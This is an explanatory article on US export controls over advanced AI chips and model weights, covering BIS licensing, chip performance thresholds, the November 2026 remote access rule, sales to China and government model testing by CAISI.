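# Export Controls on AI Models and Chips, Government Model Testing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security

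## What are export controls, and which offices run them and test AI models?

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending something abroad, or before sharing it with a foreigner at home. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The government's main tester of advanced AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is also in the Commerce Department, within its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

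BIS can forbid a sale, while CAISI tests models that companies agree to hand over. Both offices answer to the secretary of commerce, and their areas of work overlapped in June 2026, when Commerce required a license for foreign access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. If a test result can lead to a license requirement, companies have a reason to hesitate before volunteering a model for testing. The more basic legal question of what counts as exporting an AI model is also unsettled.

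### How a control works, step by step

BIS draws most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and writes its rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under separate systems, the State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury Department administers sanctions, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control exports of nuclear technology and equipment.

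An exporter first checks whether the item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, applies that term to everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some goods made abroad. A foreign product can be covered because of its American contents, usually when controlled US parts exceed 25% of its value, or 10% for exports to a few heavily restricted countries. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough. Published information and software are not covered, and neither are the results of research that scientists are free to publish.

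Being subject to the EAR doesn't by itself mean that an item needs a license, since even a pencil made in Ohio is subject to the EAR. The next step is to classify the item on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Software entries have a D instead of an A, and technology entries have an E. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a license.

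Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user, as BIS (2024) explained in guidance to industry. A product that can be shipped to a country without a license can still need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties that the government considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. It can also need one if the seller knows the buyer will put it in a supercomputer in China. Some transactions that would otherwise need a license qualify for a standing exception.

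If a license is necessary, the company applies to BIS. According to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, BIS refers the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department recommends approving it, denying it, or returning it without action. Disagreements go to an interagency dispute process. BIS then records the decision, often with conditions, and may later check that the goods are where the buyer said they would be.

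Defense officials, however, told the auditors that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the agencies had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said those conditions either repeated assurances the exporter had already given or were unrelated to the transaction. Four departments review a license, but BIS holds the file. Officials at the reviewing agencies said they had sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because that was how they got to see all the information.

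### What counts as an export

The everyday meaning of the word, a crate on a ship, is only the first of several transactions that can need a license.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | A California firm ships a server full of AI chips to Malaysia. |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Malaysian buyer sells the server to a firm in Thailand. |
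| In-country transfer | A change of end use or end user within one foreign country | The Thai firm passes the server to another company in Bangkok. |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An engineer in Austin shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India on a work visa. |
| Foreign direct product rule | A rule that extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in plants that depend on it | A factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip on equipment built with US technology. |
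| Is-informed letter | A notice to one company that it now needs a license for specified transactions | BIS writes to a chip designer that sales of one processor to China need a license. |

The law treats the Austin conversation as a "deemed export" to India, the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A "release" triggers a deemed export. BIS defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. Lawyers now argue over which of these categories, if any, fits the use of an AI model.

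US export controls reach advanced AI chips mainly through the foreign direct product rule, because factories outside the United States make most of them. The version of the rule for advanced computing applies to shipments to any location worldwide, so a chip can fall under US rules without ever having been in the country. A shipment that falls under the rules does not necessarily need a license.

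BIS can impose controls more quickly by sending a company an is-informed letter, which binds the recipient at once with no public rulemaking. The ordinary process for controlling an emerging technology under ECRA requires consultation among the departments, a public comment period, and an effort to get allied countries to join, according to GAO. The letter sets out the items or activities it covers, the policy BIS will use to judge applications, and how to apply. A company that ignores it faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach of the EAR. For goods made abroad, BIS may give the notice orally if a signed version follows within two working days.

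These letters can cover previously uncontrolled items. In the best-known case, described in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022 ahead of its October 7 rule on chip exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the letters as private and often followed by public restrictions. They appeal to the government because they are fast, and perhaps also because they are secret. But competitors and customers cannot read the rule, and no outsider can point out a mistake before it takes effect. Commerce used such a letter for the two Anthropic models in June 2026.

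### What crosses the border when the item is an AI model

Take a language model that a San Francisco company trains in a data center in Texas.

The company needs chips, which are processors that carry out vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Export law was made for physical goods like these. If the company builds a second data center in Malaysia, the chips for it travel in a crate, and a customs officer could in principle open the crate and count them.

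During the training run, the chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months until its predictions improve. Engineers measure the size of a run in training operations, the total number of arithmetic steps. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, perform roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. If the company, its staff and the chips are all American and in the United States, nothing crosses a border at this stage. If a foreign company rents the Texas chips over the internet to train its own model, the chips stay in Texas, but training data enters the country and the finished model can leave it.

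A training run produces the model's weights, the numbers it learned. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying that file to a customer's server in London sends it out of the United States, and a customer with enough chips can then run the model without the company's help or knowledge. It is harder to decide whether the company exports the weights when it gives a foreign engineer in its San Francisco office access to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 letter, concludes that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, which would make it a deemed export.

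Under the EAR, storing unclassified software or technology abroad does not count as an export if the company encrypts the data end to end to a set standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. A person who passes on the password knowing that this will cause an unlicensed release needs the same authorization as for handing over the software.

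Most customers have only API access, which means they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. A user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer back, perhaps a few kilobytes of text each way. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that this user never sees the weights, the model's architecture or its source code. The unsettled question behind the June 2026 case is whether the company has exported anything.

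Finally, the company could make an open-weight release by posting the full two-terabyte file for anyone to download. Export law restricts this option least. The EAR do not cover unclassified software and technology that count as published, which means the owner has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. On a plain reading, the company could therefore release its weights to everyone, including Chinese military laboratories, without a license. Yet the same file sent privately to one customer in London would remain subject to the EAR, whether or not any rule currently requires a license for it.

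### Which offices can compel, and which can only ask

BIS can require an export license, refuse it or attach conditions, and its special agents investigate violations. But giving software or technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person is not an export, so export rules do not let BIS stop an American company from offering a model to Americans at home. BIS is also small for its workload. GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024. The number of license applications BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, while the branch that reviews them had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

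NIST develops measurement methods, technical standards and guidelines, but it is not a regulator. Its best-known work on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. A company that ignores NIST's advice on AI breaks no NIST rule, though it may look careless to its customers or to a court.

CAISI, which began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, inherits that position. It cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release, so it works by agreement. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the AI company xAI that provide for tests before and after release, some of them in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often voluntarily give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed,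 so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. CAISI also develops tests with industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a research agreement under which it worked with the data company Scale AI on a set of 600 chemistry questions.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It too tests leading developers' models by agreement. It has no legal power to demand a model or block a launch, and no formal role in US licensing.

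### The change of names in fall 2026

CAISI has had three names in about three years. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interprets the change as a deliberate turn away from safety. Since fall 2026 the office has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its agreements and evaluations from June 2025 until then use the name CAISI.

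The latest name follows from an executive order of September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents. This changes little in law. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, for now defines SI exactly as an existing statute defines artificial intelligence, and agencies need not alter older regulations or contracts. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

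AI researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean a system far beyond human ability, but a federal document from late 2026 that mentions SI may be about an ordinary chatbot.

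## How do the controls on AI chips work?

US controls on AI chips began as limits on hardware. In October 2022, BIS started requiring a license to send chips above a set level of computing power to China. Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in a data center in Malaysia, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule against large rentals.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS controls AI chips mainly through two entries on the Commerce Control List. ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and servers that contain them. Some chips and servers belong mainly under another entry, such as the one for encryption hardware. BIS marks those with a ".z" (5A992.z, for instance) and controls them in the same way.

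The measure is total processing performance (TPP). As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, BIS starts from the manufacturer's figure for how many multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second. It doubles that figure, because each step is a multiplication and an addition, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

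Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models since 2022, peaks at about 989.5 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs half as many steps per second, which gives the same TPP.

The first version of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license only for chips that met two criteria. The first was a score of at least 4,800 on essentially this calculation. The second was an interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Large models train on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links should be much less useful for training them.

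Nvidia began selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which matched its A100 and H100 at AI arithmetic but had slower links between chips. BIS concluded that such chips still offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in The Republic of Agora, 2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the second version, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in October 2023. It removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* noted at the time. A chip designed for data centers now falls under the main entry, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more.

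BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the main entry if its density is 5.92 or more. If a manufacturer split the H100 design into four smaller chips and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could order four times as many. But the H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is roughly 19, and the quarter-size chips would need a license too because they would have the same density.

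A lower band, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data center chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below this band, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9 when the relevant limits were 2,400 and 3.2. But TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and the H20 had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it still needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and a few months later the government agreed to grant some licenses.

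### Sales to China since January 2026

BIS long reviewed Chinese applications for chips above the main threshold under a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. In late 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

The policy became law through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026. It replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, just fits. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far outside. A license is still necessary, and an applicant who wants case-by-case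 review has to meet these conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any order from a US customer, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US customers.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received since it went on sale. BIS counts this in TPP.
- No military or weapons-related user may have the chips, or log in to them from elsewhere. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to any of eight places, among them China and Russia.
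- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The rule requires independent testing by a laboratory that has its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. The laboratory may test a sample that it picks from each batch, and it confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory and links are no better than the application states. The testing covers hardware specifications, and nobody at this stage tests an AI model or asks what one trained on the chips could do.

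The United States charges a 25% import duty on Nvidia's H200 chips when they enter the country on their way to China, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*. Accounts of the policy often say instead that Washington takes 25% of the revenue. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists this among the January rule's conditions, but the rule contains no such charge. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, and sending the chips through the United States makes sense only because the January rule relaxes review for exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces the presumption of denial.

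American companies asked to send more than 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved 879,000, according to 24 Chasa's *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа*. The figures come from licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026, which is unusual. Tencent got permission for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had wanted, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000.

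Those four companies account for 272,000 chips, about 31% of the total, and all four are now on a Pentagon list of firms it accuses of aiding China's military. The timing complicates the charge against Commerce, because only Tencent was on the list throughout, as Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* points out. The Pentagon briefly added the others in February, withdrew that list, and named them again in June, after the approvals. Commerce responds that the January rule put substantial new security requirements on applicants. The rule does contain such requirements, but they rely heavily on what the exporter certifies and what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns of enforcement problems and makes the more basic objection that the policy gives China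 high-end chips it would otherwise lack.

However, the approval data do not show how many chips were delivered. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which gives it a reason to limit imports. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, under import licenses that China granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

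Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2.2% of its data center revenue, and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on November 17, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia can still seek licenses for these sales.

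### The worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on where the customer was based.

The most favored group was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive chips under a license exception. For certain transactions, Hogan Lovells explained, they had to certify that they would not transfer or rent the chips to anyone outside the group. If a planned shipment exceeded a total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export.

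Customers in most other countries had a low-volume allowance of 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that equals 1,699 H100s, the source of the White House's figure of "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs." (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) Even within the allowance, a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice to BIS, according to JD Supra.

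Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration repealed it 18 months later as part of the remote access rule, which removed the country tiers, the low-volume allowance, and an entry for model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so it still claimed authority over chips made abroad.

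### The remote access rule

Chinese companies started renting access to AI chips early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* recounts that the speech recognition company iFlyTek used cloud providers and other third parties to access Nvidia's A100 chips. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but smuggling is risky, and companies that could rent access had less need to do it.

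BIS released the remote access rule on November 15 and 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it as 91 FR 74970. It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

Its central provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A company needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold.

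National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware. The last column applies the same arithmetic to the old low-volume allowance.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP | Units that fit within 26,900,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1,699 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1,285 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 747 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 498 |
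| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 | 6 |

The new threshold is less than half the old allowance, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low. But the two figures measure different things. The allowance covered a year's deliveries to one customer, usually in a country that Washington did not regard as an adversary, while the threshold applies to the combined access that Chinese and other D:5 companies have to computing power at a site.

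The training run described earlier used 10,000 chips for 90 days. At the same speed per chip, 758 H100s would need more than three years to finish it. A Chinese company that stays under the threshold can run a modest chatbot service or adapt an existing model, but it can't train a leading model at that site quickly enough to be useful.

If it rented 700 chips in each of ten places instead, the rule would add up the capacity of any "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists this among the points industry should comment on, since BIS may treat an operator's many sites as one. Ten unconnected operators would seem to fall outside the definition. Renting from them would work poorly for training a single large model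 but could be practical for running many copies of a finished one.

### Who has to check, and what they have to check

The obligation falls first on the seller of the chips, who must now find out about its customer's customers. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data center's screening records and to be able to produce them. The screening has to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. If a data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

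The controls also cover middlemen, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. A seller needs a license if it has reason to know that a customer outside the D:5 countries trains models for a D:5 company or provides models to one, even if no Chinese company is on the data center's customer list. This could apply broadly. For example, if a Singaporean startup rents 1,000 H100s and sells a model to a firm in Shanghai, whoever supplied the chips may need a license.

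The obligation still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center in Malaysia with 10,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a company from Shenzhen. That is about 9.5 million TPP, which is allowed. It then rents another 200 to a company from Beijing. This brings the total to 12.7 million, so the operator needs a license. Although no chip has moved, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator needs the license even though it is American-owned and somebody else imported the chips.

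No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The one exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The data center must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must file details with BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. A social media company that ran its feed and chatbot on the same rented chips would lose the exclusion.

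Data centers that already served D:5 companies on a significant scale have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant" here, but lawyers assume it means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Shipments on a carrier on November 19 can proceed under the old rules if they arrive by December 21, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

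### Five more countries, and chips of Chinese design

To curb smuggling, a separate part of the rule now requires a license for advanced chips to enter, or change hands within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the parties, products and quantities to BIS every month. When judging applications, BIS will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

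Commerce can add countries to the list. It has also said it could use import restrictions or Entity List designations to respond to governments that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister had already said the week before that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

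The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own chip and have a factory elsewhere make it. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a, and BIS removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption. As a side effect, designers based in Israel, a U.S. ally, can't qualify as "authorized" under the new terms, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not separately approved.

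### Was some of this already illegal?

Along with the restriction on renting, BIS announced that an older rule had covered some rentals since 2023. That rule, in § 744.23, requires a license for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says that phrase was never limited to companies that take delivery of the chips. In its view, the phrase also covers a Chinese company that buys the chips indirectly, or one that is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of the center's computing power. BIS tells companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

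Each test catches cases that the other misses. A small data center with 700 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, is below the new threshold of 12 million TPP but far above the older test's 50% limit on Chinese business. A large one with 10,000 H100s and a fifth of its business from China passes the 50% test but fails the new one, since 2,000 chips come to about 32 million TPP. Nvidia seems to have been using the older test shortly before the new rule came out. In November it told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, but meeting that requirement is no longer enough.

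Industry lawyers are unhappy with the retroactive part of BIS's position. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In its May guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), BIS reminded exporters that the license requirement for items "for" Chinese-headquartered companies was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. But the 2023 text of that requirement did not say that renting out computing power counted. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. A company that relied on the earlier advice must now decide whether to disclose conduct it had good reason to think was legal.

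### The objections and the government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it issued the rule to keep remote computing from becoming a way around limits on physical shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule's stated aim is to prevent companies from "countries of concern" from training advanced models (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as the end of a gap that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

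The argument for restricting chip rentals is sound but incomplete. A training run produces the same weights whether the chips are in Shanghai or Johor, and the customer can download them. Any good reason to deny a company 10,000 chips is therefore also a reason to stop it from renting them.

Politics also affected the timing. The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, amid scrutiny of the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Chinese customer. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies, and some of those chips may have gone to China.

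Some objections are about the burden on businesses. Sellers have to investigate people they have no contract with, and a data center in Thailand may not want to give its customer list to an American supplier. Dechert warns lenders that a delayed or refused license can hold up a project, cut its revenue and reduce the value of the collateral. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that industry groups and foreign governments were already wary in May, when Congress was considering a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that, without it, BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

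The rule does not apply to data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Under the rule, a Chinese company would trigger a license requirement by renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not by renting them in Texas, even though the computing power is the same. There may be a case for this distinction, since American authorities can more easily monitor a data center in Texas.

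The rule is also hard to reconcile with the January policy. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Commerce approved 879,000 chips for Chinese customers, more than 1,100 times the number of H100s at which renting now requires a license. Those approvals came with a cap, a laboratory test and a list of users, but American officials are far less likely to find out who uses the chips in China than they would be at a data center in Singapore.

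## How were model weights put on the control list, and why were they taken off?

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its limits on chips, also added model weights to the Commerce Control List. The entry, ECCN 4E091, was in the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026, but BIS never enforced it.

The 4 stands for computers, and the E made weights a form of technology, so the deemed export rules applied to them.

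The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the rule that it controlled weights rather than a model's architecture or supporting code because those are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, and they produce meaningless output without trained weights. Someone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with a weapon. Weights are very easy to copy, so a single leaked file can supply everyone who wants it, without the physical smuggling that each chip requires.

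### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 applied to closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. The 90-day run on 10,000 chips described earlier uses about 3 × 10^25 operations, so a developer would need roughly 32,000 of those chips to reach the threshold in the same time. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), but not data collection and preparation.

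Sending such weights to any country required a license. BIS would presume approval for the United States' 18 favored allies and partners, and denial for companies based anywhere else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. It justified the strict policy by arguing that a single mistake could let a terrorist group obtain the weights and permanently use all of the model's capabilities.

Many companies from the favored countries would not have had to apply for a license. The rule's text, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, includes an exception for them. An American company could have kept its weights in its own data center in Warsaw, or anywhere else outside Macau and the D:5 countries, if the site met a long list of security standards.

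Some of these standards were specific to AI. The weights had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data. For each connection that gave access to the weights, the operator had to work out how fast data needed to flow out and cap the outflow at that rate. If a thief could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only passes questions to the model and answers back. For the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, this would apply to any connection capped above about 127 kilobytes per second.

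The same company could serve Polish customers over the internet without a license, because BIS put no new restrictions on API access. It could also let foreign engineers in San Francisco work with the weights, because the rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the favored countries from the deemed export requirement. But BIS would probably have refused a license to send the weights to a Polish company.

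BIS also considered the case of a foreign company that rents chips in Texas to train its own model. If it rents them through an American subsidiary, giving the subsidiary the finished weights is not an export, but the subsidiary can then send them to its parent. BIS told cloud providers to treat this arrangement as a warning sign when the parent was based outside the favored group, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. BIS warned that if the weights then left the country without a license, the provider might have aided a violation.

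The entry also affected chip sales, because companies that received chips under the license exception had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training a model covered by 4E091. The later remote access rule depends on the amount of hardware instead, so nobody has to find out how large the customer's model is.

### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS extended the control to foreign-made models through a new foreign direct product rule. The rule covers weights produced by a "plant" outside the United States if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is a controlled chip or server that is subject to the EAR. The wording comes from manufacturing, and the "plant" here is a data center.

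Suppose a company in Seoul had trained a closed model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips. The chips are subject to the EAR even though they were made in Taiwan, so the weights would have been too. The company would have needed a US license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, and it should have expected a refusal. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips would not have removed the license requirement.

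BIS argued that dangerous weights are equally dangerous wherever someone trains them, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology. Both points are reasonable, but BIS was claiming authority over one foreign company's sale of weights to another, even when the weights had never been in the United States, and it would have had few ways to find out about such a sale.

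### What the entry left out

BIS excluded any model whose weights the developer had published. This partly restated the existing exclusion for published technology. BIS added that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. It judged that, for the time being, the value of open-weight models to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks.

If anyone can download a strong open-weight model, there is little reason to steal a weaker closed one, so BIS excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced open-weight model on a range of widely used benchmarks. As open-weight models improved, the threshold could rise above 10^26 operations.

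Companies could also build on a published model and keep the result private, as long as they did not train it much further. The preamble to the rule puts the limit on extra training at 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever is higher.

### A worked example

A common way to estimate the size of a training run is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

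Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

The table applies the formula to four invented models. The last column shows what happens when the developer of model C publishes its weights, assuming that matching C would take as many operations as its developer used.

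| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Before C is published | After C is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |
| B (closed) | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| C (open-weight) | 1.5 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Does not exist yet | Not covered |
| D (closed) | 2 trillion | 25 trillion | 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |

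Model B is no longer controlled, although the model itself has not changed, because it now falls below the 1.8 × 10^26 operations needed to match a model that anyone can download.

Suppose a company fine-tunes C and keeps the new weights to itself. The limit on the extra training is 4.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of 1.8 × 10^26, because that is higher than 2 × 10^25. Training C on another 4 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the new model stays outside the control. Training it on another 6 trillion takes 5.4 × 10^25, so the company needs a license to export the new weights.

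The exclusion works less well if the open-weight developer is unusually efficient. If C outperformed B after only 8 × 10^25 operations, the exclusion, read literally, would help only closed models below 8 × 10^25, which were never covered. B would still need a license even though a better model was free to download and BIS had said it wanted to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one.

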